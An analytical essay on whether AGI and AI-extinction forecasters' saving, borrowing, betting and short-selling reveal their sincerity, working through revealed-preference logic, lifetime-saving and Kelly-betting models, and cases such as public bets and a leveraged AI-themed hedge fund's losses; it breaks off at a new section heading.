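# Inferring the Sincerity of AGI Forecasts from Forecasters' Personal Finances

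## The demand that forecasters back AGI predictions with their own money

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Critics often infer from AGI forecasters' personal finances that they don't believe their own forecasts. The critics argue that if these forecasters truly expected AGI within a few years, they would not be saving, borrowing and investing like everybody else. Economists have pressed this argument hardest, usually against forecasters who expect AI to kill everyone, but psychologists and philosophers have also made versions of it.

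The psychologist Paul Bloom went to a festival panel on AI where a computer science professor gave a 99% chance that AI would drive humanity extinct in about ten years. The professor was funny about it, and explained how an AI could bribe strangers in bitcoin to make a virus that kills everyone. Afterwards Bloom asked him how this outlook affected his own life, and whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education. The professor avoided the questions. Bloom acknowledged that it was none of his business, but guessed that the professor had seen where the questions led and did not want to admit that his views changed nothing about how he lived.

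Bloom never learned what was in the accounts. His evidence is that the professor evaded the question, and people evade questions about money from near-strangers for many reasons. A professor who had emptied his pension might have found it just as awkward to say so. The Point's *Dispatches from the present* describes a contrasting case, a friend of the writer who put the danger from AI at ten percent and was considering not saving for retirement. Two anecdotes don't establish anything about forecasters in general, but as far as anyone can tell, the friend was closer to acting on his forecast than the professor, whose stated probability was about ten times higher.

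### From a forecast to a verdict

Spelled out, the reasoning behind Bloom's questions goes like this:

1. The professor states a 99% probability of extinction within about ten years.
2. Anyone who really gave extinction that probability would stop saving for old age.
3. The professor is still saving for old age.
4. So the professor does not really give extinction that probability.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Step 3 was a guess in Bloom's case, though an observer could in principle check it. Step 2 is harder to check because it is a claim about what a whole class of people would do, which bank statements can't confirm.

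A person's credence in a claim is the probability they give to it. A forecaster is sincere if the credence they state matches the one they hold, so a sincere forecaster can still be badly wrong. Step 2 uses what economists call revealed preference, which infers what people want or believe from what they choose. The method is appealing because a pension contribution, unlike a statement, costs money. It relies on the common assumption that behavior reflects belief. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a comic dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker treats beliefs as probability distributions and assumes that they have "some correspondence to behavior", but admits that the probabilities people report often break the rules of probability.

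"Some correspondence" is about as much as anyone can safely assume, because a choice comes out of a credence and a set of wants together, and the observer sees only the choice. The want that matters most here is the marginal value of money, which is how much good one more dollar does its owner in a given scenario. Suppose a contract costs $1 today and pays $X if some AI scenario comes about. Write p for the buyer's credence in that scenario, and m for the marginal value of money there, relative to its value today. Leaving aside any dislike of risk, the contract is worth buying when

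p × X × m > 1.

Suppose a contract costs $1 and pays $10 if AGI arrives, and let m be the value of a dollar to the forecaster in that scenario relative to its value today. A forecaster with a credence of 30% and an m of 0.2 values the contract at 0.3 × $10 × 0.2 = $0.60, and refuses it. So does a forecaster with a credence of 6% and an m of 1, because 0.06 × $10 × 1 is also $0.60. An observer who assumes that m is 1 for everyone will conclude that both credences are below 10%, which understates the first by a factor of at least three. If the contract pays out only after everyone is dead, m is zero and no payout is large enough to make it worth buying.

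### What critics ask forecasters to do

The mildest demand, and the one behind Bloom's questions, is that forecasters save less. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, has not paid into his retirement account for about a decade, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He is a counterexample to the claim in a blog post, *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026), that none of the people who expect AI to end the world have changed how they live.

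Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wants believers to go further and borrow. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) wrote that he had never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that if such people took their view seriously "they obviously would so borrow". He also wants them to accept direct bets, in which he pays the pessimist in advance and collects a larger sum later if the world still exists. He first made such a bet with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

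Tyler Cowen, Caplan's colleague at George Mason, instead demands that forecasters bet against the stock market, usually through a short position, which gains when a price falls. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen (2026) recommends a cheap kind of short, the put option, which pays if a price falls below a set level before a set date and otherwise expires worthless. His advice assumes a warning period when the danger from AI is plain to investors but people can still collect money and use it. Cowen wrote that only shorts "reveal your true soul". He does not count holdings that gain when prices rise as a test of belief, because they earn a normal return even for an owner whose views are mistaken.

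Forecasters who predict something milder than extinction are also asked to bet directly. *Hey, AI Job Doomers* (2025), published by ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, challenges people who predict mass job losses with the question "Wanna bet?" One of its targets is the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, who said that AI would be able to do 80 percent of any job within five years. The demand is fairer there than in Bloom's case, because both parties would still be alive to settle the bet if the jobs disappeared, and the winner may need the money more than before.

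### Lying, idle belief and error

Critics draw three conclusions when a forecaster does none of these things, and they often switch from one to another without saying so.

When a forecaster's finances don't match their forecast, one possibility is that they are lying. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna come close to making this charge in their book *The AI Con*. According to Religion News Service, they accept that some signatories of public statements about AI risk are genuinely worried, but hold that others are running a con. They point out that many of the people who warn of extinction built careers on developing and deploying AI, an argument that has little to do with savings. A motive like that is the right sort of evidence for a charge of lying. A pension contribution is a poor substitute, because an honest person may have many reasons to make one.

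One could also conclude that the forecaster professes the belief in good faith but does not act on it. Bloom's guess about the professor was of this kind. The philosopher Neil Levy develops the idea most fully in *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), which recalls an Ipsos poll from May 2012. One person in seven around the world reported believing that the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Levy writes that few of them took out large loans they expected never to repay, and he concludes that they were not really believers. He gives no figures on their borrowing and treats the point as obvious, which it probably is for most of that 8%. He is more careful with experts, counting climate scientists as true believers partly because of non-financial behaviour, such as deciding not to have children. He thinks it is too soon to judge the experts who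 warn about AI.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call an attitude a belief if it doesn't guide action. *Symbolic Belief in Social Cognition* describes a view that reserves the word "belief" for attitudes that respond to evidence and guide action. On this view, a professed belief that does neither is closer to make-believe and serves to express a social identity. Levy disagrees with part of this in *Believing in Shmeliefs*. He argues that some reports of strange beliefs are insincere, and that much of what looks like a special make-believe attitude comes from the content of the belief. His point about content also applies to extinction forecasts. These forecasts include the claim that money will soon be useless, so a person can fully believe one and still find little to do about it with a brokerage account.

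The last conclusion, that the forecast is false, is a claim about AI, and a critic can make it without taking a view on the forecaster's honesty. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic, warned on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, called such scenarios absurd in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026). But he also defended Coxon against attacks on his character, and thought him well placed to report what people inside the leading companies believe.

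Cowen mixes the question of whether forecasters are sincere with the question of whether they are right. He suggested in August 2026 that people who worry about AI do not buy puts because, deep down, their own intuitions "realize" that it "really won't be that bad after all". Nobody can realize something untrue, so this implies both that the worriers are insincere and that their forecast is wrong. *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Cowen, 2024) made a similar move, starting with AI pessimists' failure to study short selling and going on to market prices, which it treated as a referendum that gives their predictions "zero support". Market prices may well be evidence about AI, but they are a different kind of evidence from the pessimists' own trades, and would bear on the forecast just as much if every pessimist had gone short years ago.

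A forecaster's pension bears indirectly on whether the forecast is true. Many people take AGI forecasts seriously because informed people make them, and they would lose that reason if the forecasters didn't believe what they said. But the forecasters' insincerity would not be a reason to expect the opposite, and the rest of the case for the forecast would be as strong or weak as before.

### What "AGI soon" can mean

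Step 2 of the inference also depends on which forecast the person has made. A short timeline puts substantial probability on AGI within about ten years. An extinction forecast predicts that AI will probably kill everyone. Many people combine the two, as Bloom's professor seems to have done, but AGI could also arrive soon and lead to abundance, or to a long disruption that leaves people alive and many of them out of work.

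These outcomes justify different financial choices, and sometimes the same choice for opposite reasons. Soares expects extinction, so he does not save. He distinguishes this from a fear of unemployment: "I am not really an AI job apocalypse guy". Elon Musk has predicted that within a decade or two AI will make people so rich that they won't need to save for retirement, a view that Schrager (2026) rejects in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*. A lack of retirement savings therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster expects extinction or abundance. Expecting disruption, by contrast, can be a reason to save more. Annapurna (2026), in *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, put that question to readers of the forum LessWrong, where short timelines are common. In one of the two early replies, a commenter called Ustice, who sincerely held a short timeline, reported trying to be more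 careful with money because the times ahead would be strange.

The stock market raises the same difficulty. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) splits the usual position of people who worry about AI safety into two claims: AI will advance in a transformative way, and this carries a real chance of human extinction. He argues that the second claim drives their policy proposals, but the first matters more to an investor. Such people have mostly given him bullish tips, telling him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia or contracts that pay if the whole market climbs steeply. For an investor, the opposite view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for them that their portfolios look so much like an optimist's.

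Some actual bets distinguish between the possible outcomes. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 that US output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The bet breaks even at a credence of 20%, since $60,000 is a fifth of the total pot. It requires very fast AI progress in a world that still has national accounts, so nobody should expect the people betting on it to be short the market. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* records a broader bet between him and Karnofsky, a philanthropist. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in some year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it, and otherwise loses $1,000. He expects something drastic but is undecided about its direction,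 a view that no simple bet on rising or falling share prices can express.

### Five replies

Even when the forecast is clearly specified, step 2 can fail, and forecasters and their defenders give five main reasons why it might. People are risk averse, meaning they value a gain less than an equal loss (later formulas write the strength of this as γ), so they refuse fair gambles on things they believe. Many lack liquidity, the ability to turn wealth into spendable money quickly and cheaply, because their wealth is in houses and pensions and no bank lends freely against a forecast. They hedge across scenarios, since even someone who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20%, as Ustice pointed out in reply to Annapurna. They conform, because their families and employers expect ordinary finances, and an advocate who has cashed in his pension to pay for a bunker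 will have trouble persuading legislators. And some spend their money and working years on preventing the catastrophe, which a critic who looks only for private indulgence will miss.

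## How a sincere forecast should change saving

Economists' models of how people save when they may not live to spend the money can be used to estimate how much less a sincere AGI forecaster should save. The reduction is small for some forecasts that sound alarming, and the models can imply that someone who mainly expects AI to take their job should save more. Critics assume instead that a sincere forecaster would stop saving or save much less.

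### Probability multiplied by value

The idea of measuring beliefs by betting goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who worked it out in the 1920s, and to the statisticians Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage. Someone who would rather stake $10 on rain than on sunshine presumably thinks rain is more likely. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) explains that bets suit this purpose because a bettor is only trying to profit from the way they think the world will go, not to change it.

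The inference works only if $10 is worth as much to the bettor when it rains as when it's sunny. Ramsey calibrated his scale using propositions whose truth the bettor doesn't care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral. Savage's theory assumes that someone who prefers one prize to another does so whatever happens, and that the size of the stakes doesn't change which event they would rather bet on. Human extinction is very far from ethically neutral, because bettors care about it for its own sake.

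The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem in private letters to Savage, and Baccelli works through his example. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Smith, a surgeon, thinks the odds are even, and a decision theorist tries to learn this by offering him bets. If her death would devastate him so much that money no longer mattered, he has no reason to bet on it, and the theorist records its probability as zero. In a milder version, he would enjoy everything half as much without her. His bets then give weights of 0.5 × 1 to her survival and 0.5 × 0.5 to her death, and the theorist concludes that he gives her a two-thirds chance of living. Neither set of bets breaks any of Savage's rules, so the theorist can't detect the mistake by checking the bets against them.

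Baccelli distinguishes two reasons a person might give an event no weight in their choices. They may think it can't happen, or nothing they could own would matter if it did. For a saver, the second reason applies to extinction, so someone who holds no asset that pays out after extinction may think extinction is impossible or nearly certain.

The economist Edi Karni has often pointed out how general the problem is. If a set of probabilities and values explains a person's choices, we can multiply the probability of one scenario by any positive number, divide the value of money in that scenario by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one. The new set explains the choices equally well. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that choices don't determine the probabilities, and give economic grounds for picking one set. The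 related theory in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* does yield a unique probability, but only across scenarios where some prizes are better than others, so it doesn't cover extinction, after which all prizes are equally useless.

Statisticians who ask experts for probabilities face a practical form of the same difficulty. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, which builds on a 1988 paper by Kadane and Winkler, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) compare three procedures: lotteries, payments for accuracy, and notes that pay out if the event happens. If an extra dollar is worth the same to the expert at any level of wealth, all three recover the expert's true probability. If it isn't, lotteries still do, provided the expert has no other stake in the event, which they call the no-stakes condition. Without that condition, all three can go wrong.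 Someone forecasting the end of their profession, or of everyone, does not meet it, though an epidemiologist estimating next year's flu cases may come close.

### A model with two periods

Saving avoids part of this trouble because people enjoy a dollar they spend today whatever happens later, so today's spending gives a fixed point of comparison. An observer can still at best learn the probability that savings will matter multiplied by how much they will matter. But if we assume that savings would matter as much as they ordinarily do, we can derive a definite prediction about saving from the probability.

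The usual starting point is Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. In Yaari's model, people weight the satisfaction from future spending by their probability of being alive to enjoy it. A simple version has two periods. A person divides their wealth between spending now, c₁, and spending later, c₂. Savings earn nothing, the person is not impatient, and the savings matter later with probability p and are otherwise useless. The person chooses the split that maximises

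u(c₁) + p × u(c₂).

Here u is the satisfaction from spending. In the standard form of u, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ) to someone already spending c. If γ is 2, doubling a person's spending cuts the value of their next dollar to a quarter, and if γ is 4, to a sixteenth. At the best split the last dollar does equal good in both periods, so c₁^(−γ) = p × c₂^(−γ), and therefore

c₂ / c₁ = p^(1/γ).

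The share of wealth saved is p^(1/γ) / (1 + p^(1/γ)).

| Probability that savings matter (p) | Share saved, γ = 2 | Share saved, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 41% | 46% |
| 10% | 24% | 36% |
| 1% | 9% | 24% |

The 50% in the first row comes from the model's two equal periods, so it isn't comparable to a real savings rate. The useful comparison is how far the other rows fall below it. A forecaster who gives extinction even odds, and who would have only savings to live on, saves 9% to 17% less than an ordinary person. Neighbours with the same income differ by more than that for reasons unrelated to AI. Bloom's professor, who puts the odds at 99%, should save less than half the ordinary amount if γ is 4 and less than a fifth if γ is 2. A drop that large makes the professor a good person for Bloom to have asked. Under this model, the friend in The Point's piece, at 10%, would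 cut the share saved only from 50% to about 49%.

Saving responds weakly to the forecast because each dollar taken out of old age makes the remaining ones more valuable. Someone who expects to die but turns out to be wrong will have to live on what they kept, and the model fully accounts for how bad that would be.

A person who saves 24%, a figure that appears twice in the table, may think there is a 90% chance that the money will be useless and have a γ of 2, or think the chance is 99% and have a γ of 4. Near the top of the table, a person who saves 46% thinks the chance is about 27% if γ is 2 and 47% if γ is 4. Anyone who infers a credence from a person's savings is therefore assuming a value of γ, usually without noticing.

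It is also unclear how an observer would estimate γ. Although γ is called risk aversion, in this model it measures how much a person dislikes spending less in later years than in earlier ones. A person who refuses fair coin tosses may still not mind a poorer old age. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models growth under the threat of extinction by AI, also cannot separate risk aversion from the willingness to shift spending over time, and its results are extremely sensitive to the value chosen for the parameter that represents both.

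One criticism of Yaari's formula supports the critics of forecasters. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, points out that the formula assumes people are neutral about risks to the length of their lives. If people instead dread a life that is both short and frugal, they can guard against it by spending early, so the risk of death makes them more impatient than the formula implies. In the two-period model, suppose extra satisfaction today is worth twice as much in a short life as in a long one. A p of 50% then works like a p of 33%, and the share saved drops from 41% to 37% if γ is 2, or from 46% to 43% if γ is 4. These drops are too small to make an even-odds forecaster stand out.

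People seem to save less when they expect to die sooner. Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle's *YOLO* (2019) found in a survey that young people underestimate their chances of survival. In a standard model of lifetime saving, those beliefs make the young save 26% less than they would with the true probabilities. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish collected more direct evidence in an essay on AI and interest rates. After a new AIDS therapy lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

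All of these people expected to die in a world that would carry on, and many would have had children or other heirs to save for. Someone who forecasts extinction has no such reason to save, and should if anything cut saving more than a Huntington's patient with the same odds. But the forecaster is relying on an argument rather than a test result, and so may be less sure of those odds.

### From ten years to one

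Forecasters usually give a probability over a period, while people save year by year. If the yearly risk is a constant h, a 50% chance over ten years means (1 − h)^10 = 0.5, so h = 1 − 0.5^(1/10), or about 6.7%. The professor's 99% over ten years is equivalent to about 37% a year.

In Yaari's model, a yearly risk of death raises a person's discount rate by roughly the size of that risk. Someone who used to discount the future by 1% a year would now discount it by about 8%. Their spending would fall relative to their old plan by about 3.4% a year if γ is 2 and 1.7% if γ is 4. Over ten years, these declines add up to the gap in the table between p = 100% and p = 50%.

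The conversion matters because retirement is often much more than ten years away. If a 35-year-old plans to retire at 65 and the risk stays at 6.7% a year, the probability that the savings will matter is 0.5³, or 12.5%, and the share saved falls to 26% or 37%. But many people who give even odds over ten years, and so sound the same in an interview, expect AGI to bring a single dangerous period, after which the survivors are fairly safe. For them p stays near 50% however distant retirement is, and they should save 41% or 46%.

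Nate Soares, who has stopped saving for retirement, is a useful test of the model. Gioino reported that when asked on a podcast whether there was more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, Soares replied that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". In the model, a probability of exactly 50% implies a modest cut in saving, or a cut of a quarter to a half if the danger continues for thirty years, but saving stays above zero in both cases.

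Soares therefore saves less than his stated probability requires. A critic who inferred his credence from his savings alone would have to conclude that he understates his pessimism. He may, since "more than 50%" could mean 95%. But he may instead have other wealth, or have treated a small benefit from saving as zero. His old retirement account is weak evidence, because he left Google in 2014 and employees generally can't keep contributing to a former employer's plan. His conduct fits an extinction forecast well, but it doesn't show which probability between 50% and 99% he has in mind.

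### Saving for several futures at once

So far p has put every future where savings are useless into one group. Extinction is the obvious member, and abundance is another. If extinction is likely next year, Chow and colleagues point out, nobody will be around to use the savings. If people expect to be wildly rich next year, they should spend now, while they are still comparatively poor. The authors express both effects in a formula named after Ramsey, who wrote about saving as well as betting:

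r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future (including their risk of death), g is the growth of spending, and σ is their dislike of uneven spending (called γ above). With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. A person who was certain of getting 30% richer each year would therefore want a 31% return before putting money aside.

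The popular version of the abundance argument comes from Elon Musk, who told listeners of Peter Diamandis's podcast, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years." Pujol (2026), in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, dates this version to January 2026. Pavithran (2026), in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction*, reported Musk's view again that autumn.

Gizmodo's *World’s Richest Man Says Don’t Bother Saving for Retirement* objected that a saver loses little if Musk is right, while a non-saver faces old age with nothing if he is wrong. The table uses the same reasoning, which holds even for people who mostly agree with him. Someone who thinks Musk is 90% likely to be right should still save 24% or 36%, compared with the ordinary 50%. The article also mentioned that Musk had just gone to court over a $139 billion pay package. A stake that size also brings control of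 a company, which could be worth a great deal to him even if groceries were free, so the court case may not show that he doubts money will stop mattering, as the critics' standard would imply.

Gizmodo's argument works better against Musk than against Soares. Someone who skips a holiday to save can still take it later in a world of abundance, but not after extinction. In Annapurna's LessWrong thread, StanislavKrym made the related point that rushing through a bucket list makes sense only if superintelligence would take some of the opportunities away. The two-period model doesn't capture this difference because it represents both futures only as ones where savings have no value.

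Some people with short timelines estimate the probability that transformative AI will *not* arrive before retirement, and save that fraction of the normal amount. If the chance of arrival is 50%, this rule cuts saving from 50% of wealth to 25%, compared with 41% or 46% in the model. If the chance is 90%, the rule cuts saving to 5%, compared with 24% or 36% in the model. The rule is easy to apply and changes saving in the right direction for people who expect only extinction or abundance. But it treats every dollar saved as equally valuable, so it leaves the person badly off in the future where they need the money.

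Savings can also have uses before retirement. The opening post of *Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong discussion, argued that superintelligence was likely within twenty years and that money saved for longer than that would return almost nothing. Several commenters accepted much of the forecast but rejected the advice. One wanted large savings so as to quit a job and work on making AI safe, or to pay somebody else to do it. Another imagined a period when AI could cure most diseases but not yet for everyone, and wealth helped people get treated sooner. On these views, p is the probability that money matters at *any* time before the person dies, which may be much higher than the probability that AGI fails to arrive.

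A forecast of lost wages undermines the inference most. If AI takes over most work while capital still earns a return, a person without savings has nothing to live on, and each dollar saved is worth more than it would be in an ordinary old age. StanislavKrym thought the prospect of a permanent underclass was a reason to try to stay out of it, not a reason to save less.

Suppose a worker with a γ of 2 has $100,000 to divide between now and later, and expects another $50,000 in later income. With no worries about AI, she saves $25,000 and spends $75,000 in each period. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that money will be useless later, she saves only $12,000. This is a bigger cut than the table suggests, because her later income is fixed and she can adjust only her saving. Even a 50% chance should therefore visibly change how much people save if they can count on a good pension.

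She might instead keep 50% on the ordinary future and split the rest between a future where money is useless and one where it still has value but her $50,000 income never comes. With savings of $25,000, she would have a third as much to spend without that income as in the ordinary future, so an extra dollar would do her 3² = 9 times as much good. A 5.6% chance of losing the income therefore offsets a 44.4% chance that money is useless, and she again saves $25,000. If she gives losing the income 20% and uselessness 30%, she saves about $35,000. In every case she expects AI to overturn her life with 50% probability, but her saving falls by half, stays the same, or rises by about 40% depending on how she divides that 50% between the two futures.

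Models of whole economies show a similar split. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households expect AI to replace all human labour, after which they receive shares of the income from AI labour. If wealth determines the shares, households compete for them and initially save around 80% of output. Households with the same forecasts run down their capital for the first five to twelve years if wealth doesn't affect the shares. Maresca calls the savings rates "admittedly extreme", and no real household would save 80%. But whether households save or run down their capital depends on the assumption about who will own AI, and two sincere forecasters can easily disagree about that.

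Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, applies similar reasoning to what people buy with their savings. In the model's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the fraction that goes to the typical household, leaving it 25% poorer. Shares in AI companies do well when this happens, so households pay extra for them as insurance. If the leap has a 1% chance of happening in each period, AI shares trade at roughly twice the price of other shares relative to their dividends. A higher chance of extinction shrinks the gap because households can't benefit from the insurance if they don't survive. AI agents wrote almost all of the paper and Chen's preface lists errors in it, so the figures deserve some caution. The insurance motive is an older, simpler idea that doesn't depend on these figures, and it means a person may hold AI shares because they fear what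 AI will do to their wages.

### Whether hedging can excuse anything

A critic may fairly object that this defence can explain any savings rate. On this account, a forecaster who saves less expects extinction or abundance, one who saves more fears unemployment, and one who changes nothing has balanced the two. If every savings rate is consistent with the forecast, saving can't be evidence of sincerity either, and Soares's neglected pension is no evidence that he believes his forecast.

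The critic is logically right, since Karni's rescaling of probabilities and values shows that some combination of the two will fit almost any pattern of choices. But the excuse works only if the forecaster actually holds the beliefs and values it requires, and these can be strange. Suppose the worker gives extinction a 99% chance. If the remaining 1% is an ordinary future in which she has her $50,000, she should save nothing, and would borrow if she could. To save anything close to the ordinary $25,000, she needs both a γ of around 4 and a belief that she will probably be penniless if humanity survives. With the same belief and a γ of 2, she would save only $9,000. Few people who predict extinction at 99% describe the other 1% that way. When they do mention it, they usually describe a future in which their fears were overblown, and someone who expects survival to look like that has little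 use for large savings on top of a pension.

At even odds, hedging is a much easier excuse to justify, since a 5.6% chance of losing one's income is an unremarkable belief. Hedging is therefore a good defence for moderate forecasters but not for extreme ones.

Critics can also look at how savings are held and, more informatively, how they change over time. Someone hedging against lost wages in the 2030s should want money within reach then and prefer assets that don't depend on wages. Paying extra to lock money away until 2055 fits that plan badly. If a person's credence in extinction rises from 10% to 90% and nothing else in their outlook changes, the share saved should fall from 49% to 24% or 36%, depending on γ. Hedging would not easily explain unchanged saving after such a shift unless the person's fear of lost wages had also grown.

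To find out whether it had, the critic would need to ask the forecaster. Baccelli reaches the same conclusion about betting in general: no complete solution can rely on choices alone, and the missing information has to come from something like a person's preferences in hypothetical situations. A critic could ask a forecaster how much they would save if a doctor told them that they alone had a 50% chance of dying within ten years, and how they expect to earn a living if AGI arrives and they survive. The first answer would help the critic estimate γ, and the second would help them estimate the value of money in the futures where the forecaster survives. But a forecaster could give either answer without meaning it, and the critic looked at savings to avoid relying on what forecasters say.

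## Risk aversion and limited access to money

A forecaster who announces a high probability of AGI and then turns down a bet at good odds may still be sincere. A sensible stake depends on how much risk the forecaster will tolerate and how much money they can access, and either can keep the stake small even when their credence is high.

### How much to stake on a 70% credence

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by some date, and a sceptic offers an even-money bet that returns $2 for each $1 staked if AGI arrives in time. Each dollar staked returns $1.40 on average. A person who cared only about the average would stake everything they own, and would have a 30% chance of ending up with nothing.

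The usual benchmark for a more careful bettor is the Kelly rule, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956. It picks the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. On a logarithmic scale, halving your money is exactly as bad as doubling it is good, and losing all of it is infinitely bad. If the forecaster stakes a fraction f of their wealth, the quantity to maximise is

0.7 × ln(1 + f) + 0.3 × ln(1 − f).

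At the best stake, the expected benefit of raising f slightly equals the expected harm, so 0.7 / (1 + f) = 0.3 / (1 − f), and f is 0.4. Staking 40% of wealth raises expected log wealth by 0.082, equivalent to a certain gain of 8.6%. Staking 80% lowers it by 0.071, equivalent to a certain loss of about 7%. Any stake above roughly 72% is worse than not betting, even though the odds are heavily in the forecaster's favour.

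Repeating the bet makes the reason easier to see. Someone who stakes 80% of their current wealth on each of ten bets, and wins the expected seven, finishes with 49% of what they started with (1.8⁷ × 0.2³ = 0.49). Staking 40% each time leaves them with 2.3 times what they started with.

AGI will arrive only once, so the argument from repetition doesn't oblige anyone to follow the Kelly rule here. The logarithm is just one degree of risk aversion, the case where γ is 1 in the formula already used for saving. For other values of γ and a credence of p, the best stake on an even-money bet satisfies

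(1 + f) / (1 − f) = (p / (1 − p))^(1/γ).

| Credence | Stake, γ = 1 (Kelly) | Stake, γ = 2 | Stake, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| 70% | 40% | 21% | 11% |
| 90% | 80% | 50% | 27% |
| 99% | 98% | 82% | 52% |

A forecaster with a credence of 70% and a γ of 4 stakes about 11% of their wealth. An observer who assumed the forecaster was following the Kelly rule would infer a credence of about 55%. Risk aversion explains much less in the bottom row. Someone who is 99% sure and stakes only a few percent must either be far more cautious than a γ of 4 implies or have some other reason for staking so little.

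These figures hold only if a dollar is worth the same whether or not AGI arrives. If a dollar would be worth half as much after AGI arrives, the 70% forecaster's stake falls from 40% to 8% when γ is 1, and from 11% to 2% when γ is 4.

It is also unclear what counts as wealth. Take a 35-year-old with $50,000 in savings and future wages worth $450,000 today. With a γ of 4, she should stake about $5,300 if only her savings count and about $53,000 if her wages count too. The larger sum exceeds her savings, and she can't pay a lost bet with her salary for 2040. Staking all her savings would also leave her nothing for an emergency such as a broken boiler.

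### Being right too late

When a forecaster makes a bet or takes out a loan, the relevant credence is the probability he gives to AGI arriving by the date it comes due. Suppose he borrows $100,000 at the end of 2026 at 10% interest, to be repaid in one sum at the end of 2029, because he expects AGI to have made his debts irrelevant by then. If AGI arrives in 2032, his forecast was three years off, which is good by most standards, but he still owed $133,100 in 2029.

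Forecasters who sound confident about AGI often give quite low odds of it arriving soon. If the annual risk is constant, a 50% chance of AGI within ten years means only a 19% chance within three, so a three-year loan has an 81% chance of coming due before AGI arrives. Even a 99% chance within ten years means only about a 75% chance within three. A forecaster with that 99% estimate and a risk aversion (γ) of 4 should stake 52% of their wealth on an even-money bet that AGI will arrive within ten years, but only 14% on one that it will arrive within three.

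Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value if it becomes powerful enough soon, makes this argument about debt in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). He argues that people who borrow money due back in 2033, and mean to repay it if the world still exists, have to start preparing now, so they haven't gained much spending money. He applies the same reasoning to Eliezer Yudkowsky's position, which he summarises as AGI possibly very soon, almost inevitably by 2050, and almost certainly fatal. Mowshowitz thinks even that view justifies little borrowing without a very good use for the money, because the loan may well fall due before AGI arrives.

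Borrowing to invest adds another danger, because a lender can force a sale long before the forecast date. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, runs Situational Awareness, a hedge fund built on the forecast that AI will advance very fast. The fund lost 67% in July 2026, according to an investor letter that Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how this happened, drawing on the Wall Street Journal's account. The fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital to buy shares in companies such as memory-chip makers and data-centre firms. At three borrowed dollars per dollar of capital, a 25% fall in price wipes out the capital in a position, and some of these shares fell by 30%. Banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down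 further. Citadel, a larger hedge fund, eventually bought most of the public portfolio at more than 10% below market value.

Roytburg gives the fund's size as $45 billion before the crisis and $10 billion after it. This 78% fall is steeper than the 67% in the letter, perhaps because $45 billion was the fund's peak rather than its value on 1 July.

The investor Cliff Asness summed up the affair for The Free Press as "You never go full Kelly". In the article, the phrase means chasing the highest return with no regard for loss, but the Kelly rule never risks total ruin. For shares whose price typically swings by 40% a year, the standard approximation of the rule justifies holding four times one's capital only if one expects the shares to beat the interest rate by 64 percentage points a year. Aschenbrenner may have expected something like that. If so, borrowing was consistent with the Kelly rule,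 and his error was being too sure of the path prices would take.

*Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that after the loss, in a letter dated 24 November, he still told investors to expect "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. By then the fund had stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Anyone who inferred his credence from the fund's borrowing would have to conclude that he lost confidence in AI during the last week of July. The fund invests other people's money, so its trades don't directly test what Aschenbrenner believes, but they do show that a trade can change or lose money while the forecast behind it stays the same. An investor who joined in January was up 88.5% after fees by the end of September, though *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (Hedgeweek, 2026) notes that AI shares fell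 further in October. An investor with the same forecast who joined at the start of July lost about two thirds within the month.

Buying put options avoids forced sales, but the buyer pays again each time one expires too early.

### What lenders and buyers will accept

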